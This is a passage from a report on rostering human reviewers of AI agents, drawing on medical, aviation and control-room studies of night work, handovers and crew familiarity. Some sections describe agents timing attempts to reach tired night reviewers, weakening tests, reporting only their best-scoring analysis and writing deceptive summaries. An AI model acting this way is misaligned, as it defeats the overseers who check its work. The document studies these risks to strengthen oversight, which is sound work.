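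The overnight rate for advanced examinations was about one and a half times the daytime rate, as at the Mayo Clinic. But the Mayo Clinic scans were CT, and Zhou and colleagues found hardly any difference between night and day for CT. One possible reason is that most of the Mayo Clinic readers were working outside their specialty. Fischer reports that 20 of the 32 were training in breast or musculoskeletal imaging and the other 12 in body MRI, so many of them may have found body scans harder than the subspecialists in the larger study did. If so, an organisation should worry most about night reviewers who check material outside their specialty.

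Some smaller studies find no night effect. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, which covers 1,006 X-rays, errors did not differ significantly between morning, evening and night shifts. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* reports slightly fewer corrections to night reports than to daytime ones at one hospital. The hospital limits shifts to 12 hours and gives staff 24 hours' rest before a night shift and 48 hours after it. Its radiologists also had a lighter load at night, at 20 reports an hour compared with 26 during the day. The researchers plausibly credit the lighter load and the rest, but the Mayo Clinic readers also had lighter nights and generous rest, and they did worse at night.

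These studies suggest that night work raises the miss rate by up to about half when the material is difficult, and by little or nothing when it is routine. An organisation would struggle to confirm an effect of that size in one reviewer, because detecting a fall in catch rate from 90% to 85% would take about 690 planted tests on each shift, compared with 62 for a fall to 70%.

### Trials of shorter shifts for doctors

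If tired people make more mistakes, shorter shifts should help. Hospitals have tested this in randomised trials with residents, the doctors in training who have traditionally worked shifts of 24 hours or more in the United States. The trials are only indirect evidence about oversight, because residents mostly treat patients rather than check someone else's work, but they show what can happen when an employer changes shifts to reduce fatigue.

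*Effect of Reducing Interns’ Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. On the traditional schedule, three interns (first-year residents) shared the work, and each stayed overnight every third night, working up to 34 hours in a row. On the new schedule, four interns shared the work, and each worked no more than about 16 hours in a row. Physicians followed the interns day and night to record possible errors, and two other physicians rated each incident without knowing which schedule was in use.

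Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 100.1 on the new one. Serious diagnostic errors, which are closest to a reviewer's mistakes, fell from 18.6 to 3.3, though the second figure represents only about three errors. The share of interns' serious errors caught before they reached the patient hardly changed, from 52% to 55%. Nurses and senior residents probably caught many of these errors, and their hours had not changed.

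Sixteen years later, a larger trial called ROSTERS found the opposite. In *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), six children's intensive care units used each kind of schedule for eight months of data collection, in random order. Without 24-hour shifts, residents slept 52.9 hours a week instead of 49.1 and did better on tests of alertness. But they made 97.1 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days, compared with 79.0 on the schedule with long shifts. After statistical adjustment, the rate was 53% higher.

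The researchers suspect that workload was the cause. In 2004 the hospital had added a fourth intern, which kept each intern's daily workload constant, but in ROSTERS the average number of patients per resident rose from 6.7 to 8.8. The three units with the heaviest workloads at the start got worse, and the one with the lightest improved. Charles Czeisler, one of the researchers, says in Brigham and Women's Hospital's *Randomized trial of shorter work shifts traces error rates* that each resident at one hospital already had ten patients, and that another 25% can bring such a unit to "a breaking point".

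The statistical support for this explanation is weak because the estimated effect of shorter shifts depends on how the researchers adjusted for workload. When they treated patients per resident as a continuous number, shorter shifts appeared to cut errors by 46%. When they sorted workload into quarters, the apparent reduction was 26%, and when they sorted it into thirds, shorter shifts appeared to raise errors by 32%.

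The two trials also differ in the errors made by other staff. In the 2004 trial, subtracting the serious errors that involved interns from the total leaves about 57 per 1,000 patient-days on the traditional schedule and 58 on the new one, as one would expect if the new schedule worked by giving interns more rest. In ROSTERS, the same subtraction for residents leaves about 53 on the schedule with long shifts and 84 on the one without them, so something besides the residents' own condition must have changed. Overstretched residents may have passed work on to colleagues, or the people recording errors, who knew which schedule was in use, may have recorded more of them.

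Two other trials, FIRST and iCOMPARE, compared limits on shift length with more flexible rules. FIRST covered 118 surgical training programmes and found no significant difference in deaths or serious complications, according to AHRQ PSNet's *National Cluster-Randomized Trial of Duty-Hour Flexibility in Surgical Training* (2017). iCOMPARE, in internal medicine, found no change in mortality, though the ROSTERS researchers think the trial was too small to detect one.

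iCOMPARE was also a weak test of fatigue. Doctors under the stricter rules slept 7.03 hours a day and those under the flexible rules 6.85, according to JournalFeed's *Resident Schedule Perfection?*. That is a difference of 11 minutes, compared with about half an hour in ROSTERS and nearly an hour in the 2004 trial. Death is also a coarse measure of error, because colleagues catch many mistakes and most of the rest do not kill anyone. A company that judged its night reviewers by the number of security incidents would have the same difficulty, since a large fall in their catch rate might not produce an incident for years.

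Pooling more studies doesn't resolve the disagreement. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, reviewed 108 studies, only eight of them randomised. Across all the studies, shorter shifts were associated with about 11% lower odds of death within 30 days, but the randomised trials showed no benefit. When the researchers left out studies that ran for more than five years, the benefit disappeared outside surgery. Medical care may have improved over those years, which would make any reform look beneficial in a before-and-after comparison.

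### Tired reviewers or more frequent changes

Shorter shifts require more handovers, and information can get lost at each one. Suppose dangerous outputs arrive evenly around the clock, and a reviewer catches 90% of them in the first eight hours of a shift and 80% after that. With two 12-hour shifts a day, the lower rate applies for eight of every 24 hours, so the average is about 87%. Three eight-hour shifts keep the rate at 90% but add one handover a day.

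The three-shift roster is better unless each handover does as much harm as the tiredness did, for example by lowering the next reviewer's catch rate by 10 points for a full eight hours. A few minutes of confusion at the start of a shift would not do that much harm. Losing the history of a long-running dispute with an agent might, because the new reviewer would lack it for the whole shift.

In the hospital trials, extra handovers did not reliably cancel out the benefit of rest. The 2004 schedule had more handovers and still reduced errors, with the help of a written template and an hour's overlap in the evening. In ROSTERS, more patients were handed over each evening at all six hospitals, but only three hospitals had more errors and one had far fewer.

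The calculation also assumes that the organisation can find a third person each day without putting fewer people on each shift. If it shortens shifts without hiring anyone, each reviewer may have a longer queue and could miss more despite being well rested, as the residents in ROSTERS may have done.

### Whether AI help evens out the day

Colonoscopy offers direct evidence on time of day and AI. A doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the usual measure of quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence*, combined two randomised trials in Wuhan with 1,780 patients. They compared examinations that ended early in the morning or afternoon session with those that ended late, after 11 a.m. or after 3 p.m.:

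| AI help | Adenomas found, early | Adenomas found, late |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Marks possible growths on the screen | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Monitors how the doctor withdraws the camera | 19.5% | 20.0% |
| Both | 27.8% | 35.4% |

The late-session decline in detection disappeared only where the AI monitored how the doctor moved the camera as well as marking growths. With marking alone, the detection rate still fell by about two-fifths, though the drop missed significance (p = 0.08) in a group of only 268 patients. Lu and colleagues conclude that AI could overcome the decline, since the difference between early and late was no longer significant in any group with AI help, but these results don't support so broad a conclusion. It makes sense that monitoring the camera matters, because software can't mark a growth that never appears on the screen, and doctors who hurry late in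 a session leave more of the bowel unseen. For someone checking an AI agent, a warning on the screen may likewise help less than a tool that makes the reviewer open the parts of the record they would have skipped.

The trials randomly assigned AI help but not the time of the examination. More of the late patients came because of symptoms or other findings rather than for routine screening. This could affect how many had adenomas, although the researchers adjusted for it.

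A study in Montreal, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026), found nearly the reverse. It analysed 1,700 examinations by their place in the doctor's day. Without AI, the detection rate stayed at about 40%. With software that marks growths, it was 49.9% in the first three examinations and 39.9% in later ones, so the benefit disappeared. The researchers suggest that doctors tired of the alerts, but they did not measure how doctors responded to each one.

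In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, by contrast, the gain from AI was larger after noon (15.6 points) than before it (11.0 points). *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis* followed two doctors and found no significant effect of AI in either half of the day. It is therefore unclear whether marking software makes performance more even across the day. Whether it does may depend on how often it raises false alarms.

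### Checks on AI agents at night

The colonoscopy studies cover the working day, and they measure how much doctors found with AI help, not how often they corrected its mistakes. Anthropic's experiment with coding agents grouped testers by how many requests they had answered, not by time of day. Radiology is a rough guide to how night work might affect a reviewer's catch rate, but an agent may disguise what it does, a problem radiologists don't face when reading scans.

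An agent can also keep trying until it reaches a tired reviewer. The attempt on myNetwork lasted 34 hours, long enough to include the hours before dawn wherever the maintainer lives. If night work raises a reviewer's miss rate from 10% to 15%, and attempts are independent, an agent that makes one attempt by day and one at night has about a 24% chance of getting at least one past the reviewers, compared with 19% for two daytime attempts.

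How much this matters depends on the kind of check. A proposed code change can usually wait until morning, so a team can avoid the problem by not allowing anyone to approve risky changes overnight, though this delays those changes and makes the morning queue longer. Live monitoring cannot wait, because the agent is already acting. Some hospitals have handled a similar problem by sending night scans to radiologists in another time zone. Patient Safety Solutions describes a small American hospital that sent its scans to Israel, where it was daytime.

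When outputs can wait, an organisation can also properly measure how the time of day affects checking. It could randomly choose half of the outputs that arrive overnight for an immediate check and hold the other half until morning, so that both groups contain the same mix of work. Both halves would include planted tests, and the same reviewers would take turns working nights and days. Hospitals could not do this with patients who need an answer during the night, because those cases cannot be held until morning.

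## What is lost and caught when one reviewer hands over to another

Shorter shifts keep reviewers fresher but add handovers, so anyone drawing up a roster needs to know their drawbacks. A handover is meant to pass on both information and responsibility, but it can pass on one without the other. The incoming reviewer may become responsible for an AI agent without knowing what it did that afternoon, or both reviewers may know what it did while each believes the other is in charge.

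### From one reviewer to the next

Suppose a reviewer has watched a coding agent since noon and a colleague takes over at 8 p.m. The first reviewer knows what the agent tried, which of its explanations seemed odd, which changes they have read carefully and what would make them stop the run. They pass on some of this in writing or in conversation. The colleague takes in part of it and fills the gaps from the screen. At some point, the colleague also becomes responsible for acting if something goes wrong.

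Some information is lost at each of these steps, and the rest soon goes out of date. *For Residents, by Residents*, which describes a handover tool for hospital doctors, cites earlier research in which four out of five handover sheets contained at least one error, most often a missing medicine. Half of the documents became inaccurate or outdated within six hours on an average night shift, and only 40% were still current by morning. A note about an AI agent could go out of date faster, since an agent can rewrite a large part of a program in an hour.

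The same source estimates that a patient is handed over 15 times during a five-day hospital stay. If each handover passed on 95% of the details that matter, and nobody could recover a lost one, 46% would remain after all 15. In practice people recover many details from the records, but they can't recover a suspicion that nobody wrote down.

### Suspicions, unfinished checks and old approvals

A reviewer may leave out a suspicion because it seems too vague to mention, but that suspicion can matter a lot to the next check. The earlier reviewer with d′ = 2 catches 84% of bad outputs at the best threshold when 2% of outputs are bad. If an odd exchange with the agent raises the chance that its next change is bad to 20%, and mistakes are as serious as before, the best threshold falls from 1 to about −0.25. The catch rate rises to 99%, but the reviewer also stops about 60% of good changes. A successor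 with the same skill and priorities who never hears about the exchange will keep the threshold at 1 and catch only 84%.

Unfinished checks also get lost when the outgoing reviewer's summary is vague. "The network code looks fine" may mean that the reviewer read all of it, read half of it, or saw that the tests had passed. The successor will probably assume the first and not look again. *Best Practices in Shift Handover Communication* (Parke and Mishkin, 2005) lists miscommunication at shift handover among the causes of the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people, and of a 1991 airliner crash in Texas, which killed all 14 on board.

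An approval can also seem broader after a handover than it was when given. If the outgoing reviewer let the agent go online once to download a library, the successor may see only that someone approved network access and treat the matter as settled. Doctors call a similar problem diagnostic momentum, in which a provisional diagnosis seems more certain each time a new team repeats it. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* points out that when a patient moves to a ward, the emergency doctors have to pass on their reasoning, the tests still pending and when someone should call for help. For an approval, the equivalent is what the reviewer approved, on what evidence, and what would be a reason to reconsider.

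### Harm to patients under a covering doctor

The classic evidence that doctors who don't know a patient are a risk comes from a teaching hospital in the early 1990s. Petersen, Brennan and colleagues (1994), in *Does housestaff discontinuity of care increase the risk for preventable adverse events?*, followed 3,146 patients over four months. Junior doctors confidentially reported complications of treatment, and three specialists judged 54 of these potentially preventable. The researchers compared each affected patient with two similar patients who had not been harmed.

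A doctor from another team was covering in 14 of the 54 preventable cases (26%), compared with 12% for the other patients. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the odds of preventable harm were 6.1 times as high under a covering doctor (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 26.7). The estimate is very imprecise because it is based on so few events. Covering doctors also tend to work when the usual team has gone home, so the time of day may explain part of the difference.

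Even if cover caused the whole increase, abolishing it would have eliminated only about a fifth of the preventable events, because the patient's own team was in charge during 74% of them.

Two later studies did not find this link. Fletcher, Singh and Schapira (2016), in *Inpatient housestaff discontinuity of care and patient adverse events*, found no relationship between changes of junior doctor and harm at three sites. O'Leary, Turner and Christensen (2015), in *The effect of hospitalist discontinuity on adverse events*, found none for transfers between hospitalists, who specialise in treating inpatients. This may be because a hospitalist who takes over a patient becomes that patient's doctor, while a covering doctor may only be trying to keep the patient stable until morning. Hospitals may also have become better at handovers in the two decades after Petersen and colleagues' study.

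### The I-PASS programme

The best-known attempt to improve handovers is I-PASS, which researchers tested in children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The name stands for the five parts of each handover. The outgoing doctor gives the illness severity, a patient summary, an action list of remaining tasks, and "situation awareness and contingency plans", meaning what might go wrong and what to do then. In the last part, synthesis by the receiver, the incoming doctor must repeat the main points back. Hospitals also ran a two-hour workshop and an hour of role play, had senior doctors observe handovers and give feedback, and put up posters.

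Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, measured errors at each hospital for six months before and six months after the programme was introduced, at the same time of year. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100. Handovers took hardly any longer, at 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4.

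The study compared each hospital with its own past, so anything else that improved during the year could have contributed. Some details support the researchers' view that the programme was responsible. Written and spoken handovers also became much more complete, while unpreventable harm stayed about level. The two physicians who classified each incident didn't know whether it happened before or after the change.

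There are also reasons for some caution. The nurses who collected the incidents did know, and errors in taking histories and examining patients fell from 43 to zero. Better handovers probably couldn't have prevented all of these, so people may have started to record or classify errors differently. Medication errors, about half of the total at the start, barely changed.

Much of the improvement came from two hospitals that had more than 50 errors per 100 admissions at the start. Without them, the overall drop would have been 13%. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one hospital, errors rose from 22 to 26 per 100 admissions, though that rise could be due to chance. Since every hospital introduced the whole package at once, the study can't show which part helped. An earlier study by the same group at a single hospital also found fewer errors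 after a similar programme.

For reviewers of AI, I-PASS is good evidence that a brief, structured handover can convey more information without taking more time. It is weaker evidence about how much more often reviewers would catch mistakes, because the study counted errors in all of a patient's care rather than how often one doctor caught another's mistake.

### Why anaesthesia handovers looked dangerous

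Anaesthetists sometimes go home mid-operation and leave a colleague in charge of the patient. In *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?*, Zou, Chen and Zhang (2026) reviewed 14 studies of these handovers. The largest, by Jones and colleagues, used the records of 313,066 patients who had major surgery in Ontario. Within 30 days, 44% of patients with a handover had died, returned to hospital or had a major complication, compared with 29% of those without one.

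Operations with a handover were longer than those without (321 minutes on average, compared with 199) and more often urgent (42%, compared with 27%). Adjusting for these and other differences cut the gap from 14 percentage points to 6.8. If handovers caused the remaining gap, they would harm about one extra patient in every 15.

Meersch, Weiss and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in a trial called HandiCAP, reported in *Effect of intraoperative handovers of anesthesia care on mortality, readmission, or postoperative complications*. At 12 German centres, they randomly assigned 1,817 patients to have a complete change of anaesthetist during surgery or to keep the same one. A comparable set of bad outcomes occurred in 30% of the handover group and 33% of the other group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.8 points fewer bad outcomes after a handover to 1.9 points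 more, which is hard to reconcile with the 6.8-point increase estimated for Ontario.

The most likely explanation is that trouble during surgery leads to handovers. An operation that goes badly takes longer, so it is more likely to outlast the anaesthetist's shift. *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications* notes that the length of surgery is associated with both handovers and complications. Adjusting for length only partly solves the problem, because a five-hour operation that surgeons planned as two hours is more likely to have gone badly than one they planned as five.

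The other studies fit this explanation fairly well. If handovers are rare, the few that occur are more likely to involve an operation that has gone wrong. In two Canadian studies where only 1.9% of operations had a handover, the adjusted risk of death was 45–50% higher after one. In two American studies of heart surgery, where 9% and 18% of patients had a handover, the risk was about 15% higher. In an American study of other surgery, where 40% had one, it was 8% higher. The pattern is rough, since a study of children's surgery with a handover rate of 7% found no increase. Teams may also get better at handovers with practice.

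Zou and colleagues conclude that handovers generally raise the risk, reporting an average 44% increase in death and complications combined across eight studies. But the studies' adjusted results range from an 11% decrease to a 44% increase, and six show a change of no more than 12% in either direction. The average of these results must be below 44%, so the reported figure probably comes from raw rates that aren't adjusted for how difficult the operations were.

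A company that compared AI tasks that changed reviewers with tasks that didn't could wrongly blame the handovers for missed errors. The tasks that change reviewers are the long ones, and an agent often takes long because it has run into difficulty. Those tasks would contain more missed errors even if the handovers did no harm. To measure the effect of handovers, the company would have to choose at random which long tasks change reviewers.

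HandiCAP doesn't show that reviewers can hand over AI tasks safely, because the incoming anaesthetist could see the patient, the monitors and a surgeon who had been there throughout. Someone who takes over an agent at 8 p.m. may have only a log and a colleague who is about to leave. HandiCAP's result doesn't depend on an unusually good procedure, though, since none of its hospitals used a standard handover protocol.

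### How control rooms change shifts

Control-room staff have to hand over while the system keeps running, as do people overseeing an AI agent. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004) looked for 21 handover strategies in 422 hours of observation at NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They found 19 of the strategies in at least one place.

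In all four settings, people handed over face to face, and the incoming person asked questions. The outgoing person stayed responsible until the conversation was over, and everyone in the room could see when responsibility passed. At the nuclear plants, the incoming person took the outgoing person's seat. An ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in your headphones before the other person had finished, because plugging in meant taking over.

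Mission control had the most thorough procedure. The outgoing controller wrote a paragraph about the shift, the incoming controller read the recent log, and the two worked side by side for an hour. Colleagues listened in over the audio system and could correct mistakes. Controllers also passed on the reasons behind their positions. One explained why a power unit with a hydraulic leak should stay off during the shuttle's return, so that the next controller could defend this view if others reopened the question. Staff once delayed a handover for several hours because they had not yet diagnosed a fault in a power unit.

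Patterson and colleagues never saw anyone repeat the information back or go through it in the same order every time, both of which are central to I-PASS. One reason may be that control rooms have large displays that show the state of the system at a glance, so people have less to tell each other. The study describes what experienced staff do but did not test whether it works, so repeating information back might have helped in the control rooms too.

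Parke and Mishkin, who studied the teams that operated NASA's Mars rovers, recommend that a handover cover problems, hypotheses and intentions, not just events. They also advise longer handovers when the situation is abnormal, when either person is new, or when the person taking over has been away for a few days. To support their concern about handovers, they cite a study of American air traffic control in which a quarter of operational errors occurred within 15 minutes of one controller relieving another. How worrying this is depends on how long controllers stay at a position. If errors were spread evenly over that time, a quarter would fall in the first 15 minutes of a one-hour stay, but only an eighth in the first 15 minutes of a two-hour stay.

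### What a newcomer notices

A handover also gives the incoming person a chance to see a mistake that the previous person has stopped seeing. Psychologists call it a fixation error when a person settles on one explanation and doesn't revise it as new evidence comes in. Patterson says in Ohio State's *Strategies could make for safer shift changes at hospitals* that "one way to break that fixation is to bring in a new person".

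At 16 handovers in mission control, the people taking over asked 75 questions, eight of which were attempts to detect errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Some of them therefore challenged what they heard, but these counts don't show how many errors they found. Patterson and colleagues cite two older studies for the claim that a fresh perspective helps people detect fixation errors. The Mars rover teams also tried to benefit from a fresh perspective by having their third shift review the next day's commands with the second shift before anyone sent them to the rover. Parke and Mishkin regard this handover as both a risk and a source of fresh eyes.

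A handover can cause as many problems as the newcomer catches. Researchers interviewed anaesthetists about their errors and near misses, and in preliminary results from one hospital, changes of staff had caused as many incidents as they had uncovered or corrected. The first hospital studied had very different results, perhaps because the two hospitals carried out handovers differently.

Losses and gains at a handover can cancel out. Suppose an agent's work contains ten errors at the end of a shift, and the outgoing reviewer has noticed six but not yet dealt with them. If the successor hears about five of those six and finds one of the other four, the handover makes no difference to the number of errors caught. The same may have happened in HandiCAP, where a rested anaesthetist could have made up for some lost information. A better handover note would list all six known errors without necessarily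 making the successor worse at finding the others.

The note could make the successor a worse reviewer, though, if it also says that everything else is fine. A newcomer who hears the previous reviewer's conclusions first may adopt them. In the control rooms, newcomers looked at the displays and often the log before or during the conversation, which let them compare what they heard with what they had seen themselves. A reviewer of AI could do the same by reading the task and the agent's changes before reading the outgoing reviewer's opinion of them.

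### AI tasks that outlast a shift

Agents now work long enough for these problems to arise in ordinary software teams. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. The agent ran until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the previous default.

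That engineer set the task and received the results, so little could get lost between people. In a team with a roster, a colleague may approve the pull requests the next morning. The colleague can see what the agent changed but may not know what the first person asked for, which shortcuts they had ruled out, or what had already worried them.

An overnight task can also leave nobody in charge for hours. If the evening reviewer thinks the job ended with their shift and the morning reviewer thinks it starts at 7 a.m., the agent runs unsupervised in between, even though both names appear on the roster. Control rooms avoid this by requiring the outgoing operator to stay until someone takes over. A software team could have the agent pause whenever no reviewer has accepted responsibility for it. Hospitals don't have this option, because a patient's illness can't be paused. However, pausing the agent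 gives up some of the time the team hoped to save by running it overnight.

### A handover note for an overnight task

Suppose an evening reviewer asks an agent to reduce a photo-sharing service's memory use. The agent starts at 9 p.m., the reviewer goes off duty at 11 p.m., and a colleague takes over live monitoring until 7 a.m., when a morning reviewer decides whether to merge the result. A hurried note to the morning reviewer might read: "Going well, memory down 12%, all tests pass. Merge if it reaches 20%." Even if every statement in the note were true, it could lead the morning reviewer to approve a bad change.

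A better note could adapt the parts of I-PASS and add the suspicions and approvals that people tend to leave out:

| Part | What the note contains |
|---|---|
| Risk | High. This code handles private photos, and a mistake could expose them. |
| Task so far | I asked for 20% less memory with no change in what users can do. At 11 p.m. the agent had reached 12%. |
| Checks still to do | I read the changes to image storage. I have not read the changes to the upload code, and only the tests support them. |
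| Suspicions | At 10:40 p.m. the agent weakened a test instead of fixing the code. I restored the test but did not look for other cases. |
| Approvals | One download of one named library, tonight only. I approved no changes to who can view photos. |
| If something goes wrong | If viewing permissions have changed, reject everything and call me. If memory falls by more than 30%, check whether a feature has disappeared. |
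| Morning reviewer's reply | "I'll compare every test with yesterday's version, then read the upload code. I'll treat any permission change as unapproved." |

The morning reviewer's reply shows whether they understood the note. If they had written "I'll merge once it reaches 20%", the evening reviewer would have known that they had not understood the warning about the tests. The reply therefore has to come while the evening reviewer can still answer, for example by phone before going to bed.

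The note also becomes outdated as soon as the agent resumes work. The morning reviewer can use it to learn the task, its limits and where to look, but needs the overnight colleague's own notes and a record of the run to learn what happened after the note was written.

### When the agent writes the summary

A morning reviewer who relies on the agent's summary of the night lets the agent choose much of the evidence for checking its own work. Reviewers may still ask for a summary because often only the agent followed the whole run, and its account is quick to get and may be clearer than anything a tired colleague would write.

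This is a problem even if the agent is not trying to deceive anyone. If it misunderstood the task at 1 a.m., its summary will probably contain the same misunderstanding. If it tried 40 approaches and kept the one with the best score, the summary may mention only that one. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents tried 100 statistical models and reported one. Reviewers saw only a summary of the chosen analysis and could not have discovered how the agent had picked it. A deceptive agent is worse, because it can write a summary to fit what the next reviewer expects. The agent in the AISI incident had already used detailed arguments to make a man doubt his own correct objection.

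Suppose the agent's summaries mention the problem in 60% of bad runs, and a reviewer catches 90% of the mentioned problems and 20% of the omitted ones. The reviewer then catches 62% of all problems. A reviewer who caught every mentioned problem, but still 20% of the omitted ones, would catch only 68%. If the summaries instead mentioned 90% of the problems, the first reviewer would catch 83%. In this example, improving the summaries helps more than reading them more attentively.

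Software outside the agent's control can automatically record some of the most useful facts, including every file the agent changed, every test it altered or removed, every permission it requested and every action that a safeguard blocked. NASA's controllers had similar automated logs of changes in sensor data. Patterson and colleagues judged that such logs could supplement a conversation between people but not replace it, because they didn't highlight which changes were significant or unexpected. A second AI model could read the full record and flag some of the significant or unexpected entries, although it might overlook the same things as the first.

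A team could test how much the source of the summary matters by planting errors in some completed runs and giving these, along with unaltered runs, to reviewers who had not seen the work. The team would randomly assign each reviewer to start from the agent's summary, a colleague's note or the automatic list of changes, and all reviewers could open the full record. The catch rates would show which starting point works best, and the records of what each reviewer opened would show whether a well-written summary had stopped people from looking further.

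## Substitutes, rotation and crews that know each other

A reviewer can learn about one night's work from a good handover note, but it takes months in the job to become familiar with colleagues, the equipment or the agent being checked. Someone who knows their colleagues knows whose doubts to take seriously and whom to phone at 3 a.m. Someone who knows the equipment can stop an agent without searching for the right control. Someone who has checked the same agent for months knows how it usually behaves, but may also have come to expect its work to be fine.

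Familiarity with colleagues and equipment mostly helps, while familiarity with the thing being checked can help or harm. The effect of a roster change therefore depends on which kind of familiarity it disrupts.

### Accidents on a crew's first day together

Airlines often pair pilots who have never flown together. One pilot flies and the other monitors, so the monitoring pilot partly reviews the flying pilot's decisions. *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1994) covers 37 accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. In 31 of them, someone in the cockpit failed to notice or challenge a colleague's mistake.

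In fewer than half of the accidents, investigators knew whether the captain and first officer had flown together before. Of the 15 accidents with this information, 11 happened on the pair's first day together. Of the 16 with information about individual flights, 7 happened on the pair's first flight.

Interpreting these shares requires knowing how often crews are new, so the NTSB asked four airlines how long pairings lasted in one month of 1993. Each pairing has only one first day, so if pairings lasted 3.3 days on average, about 30% of all days would be first days.

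| | First flight together | First day together |
|---|---|---|
| Major airline 1 | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Major airline 2 | 3.9% | Not available |
| Small passenger airline | 10.5% | 30.3% |
| Small cargo airline | 7.1% | Not available |
| Accidents in the study | 44% | 73% |

Luck alone doesn't explain the gap. Even if 30.3% of all days were first days, the chance that 11 or more of the 15 accidents would fall on first days is below one in 1,000.

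Taken at face value, the figures make a crew's first day together about six times as risky as a later day if the small airline's share is typical, and about 38 times as risky if the major airline's is. Unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap. For example, more than half of the first officers in these accidents were in their first year in that role, and new first officers may also change captains more often.

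The missing records are a bigger problem. If none of the 22 accidents without information happened on a first day, the first-day share drops from 73% to 30%, which is normal for the small passenger airline. On the same pessimistic assumption, first flights would still account for 19% of the accidents, more than the normal share at any of the four airlines. New crews probably did have more accidents, but the records are too incomplete to show how many more.

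### Tired teammates and rested strangers

A simulator avoids some of these problems because every crew faces the same flight. In 1986, Foushee, Lauber and colleagues at NASA published *Crew factors in flight operations. Part 3*, a study of fatigue in 20 volunteer airline crews. Half flew the simulator two to three hours after finishing a busy three-day trip, and the rest flew it after at least three days off duty. During the flight, a mechanical fault gave every crew a lot of extra work.

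The crews who had just come off a trip were significantly more tired, but an expert observer rated their performance significantly better. They also talked to each other more. The researchers' explanation, quoted on the blog Isegoria, is that most of the tired crews had just spent three days working as a team, while most of the rested pilots had not recently worked with their partner. When the researchers reanalysed the data, having recently flown together mattered far more than fatigue, and crews who had done so made fewer serious errors.

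Recent practice may also explain the result, because the tired pilots had just spent three days flying, while the rested ones were coming back from a break. With only 20 crews, and with familiarity and recent practice so closely linked, it would be hard to separate their effects. A cleaner experiment would take pilots who had all just finished a trip and randomly give half of them a new partner.

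The study gives schedulers a reason not to split up a team that works well just to give each member slightly more rest, but it doesn't show that teamwork makes up for a night without sleep.

Some US Air Force crews stay together indefinitely, which allows a test of much longer familiarity. In *Crew resource management*, Barker, Clothier and colleagues (1996) compared nine of these fixed crews with eight crews who had been teamed for a short time, using a simulated tanker flight that included an emergency. The fixed crews made more minor errors, 4.4 per mission against 2.6, but the two groups did not differ in major errors or teamwork.

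Barker and colleagues suggest that performance may decline when crew members know each other too well, but their evidence is thin. They compared several outcomes across 17 crews and found a difference only in minor errors (p = 0.036). The sample is also too small to rule out a difference in major errors.

Still, the two simulator studies are compatible. Most of the familiar crews at NASA had just spent three days together, whereas the Air Force crews had no set end date. Perhaps pilots gain most of the benefit within a few days and then start to assume that the other has done the job properly. Pilots also have to check each other's work, and a first officer who knows the captain well may find it easier to speak up about a mistake but see less reason to look for one.

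People who check AI can be familiar with their colleagues but not with the agent they check, or the reverse. For example, a team can keep the same members for years but change which agent each of them checks. Familiar colleagues also matter less to someone who approves code changes alone than to people who monitor agents together in a control room.

### Substitute doctors

A substitute is often new to the people, the tools and the cases all at once. American hospitals regularly hire outside doctors, called locum tenens physicians or locums, to fill in when a regular doctor is away. Locums generally have no relationship with the patients and may never have used the hospital's electronic records or worked with its staff, according to Harvard Medical School's *When the Doctor's Away*.

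Their patients were nevertheless about as likely to survive. *Association Between Treatment by Locum Tenens Internal Medicine Physicians and 30-Day Mortality* (2017), by Blumenthal and colleagues, analysed 1.8 million hospital admissions of people on Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for older people. Locums treated 38,475 of them. The researchers compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for differences between patients:

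| | Locum | Regular doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days | 8.83% | 8.70% |
| Average stay | 5.64 days | 5.21 days |
| Returned to hospital within 30 days | 22.80% | 23.83% |
| Spending under Medicare Part B | $1,836 | $1,712 |

The difference in deaths was not significant, and the confidence interval rules out more than about one extra death per 220 patients. The other differences were all significant. Locums plausibly made equally good decisions but needed more time and money, perhaps because they had to look up what a regular doctor would have known. If a substitute reviewer of AI works in the same way, the organisation should expect them to take longer but catch as many problems, provided it allows the extra time. A substitute with a fixed quota would have to make up that time elsewhere in the work.

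This result is more reassuring than that of the earlier study by Petersen and colleagues, in which the odds of preventable harm were about six times as high under a covering doctor. The kind of cover may explain the difference, because a locum can take over the whole job instead of covering for a night. In Reuters' *Hospital patients are safe with substitute doctors* (2017), Bilimoria, an outside expert, points out that the locum study offers no insight into doctors who fill in for only a day or a week. He adds that similar death rates could hide differences in how patients with particular diseases fared.

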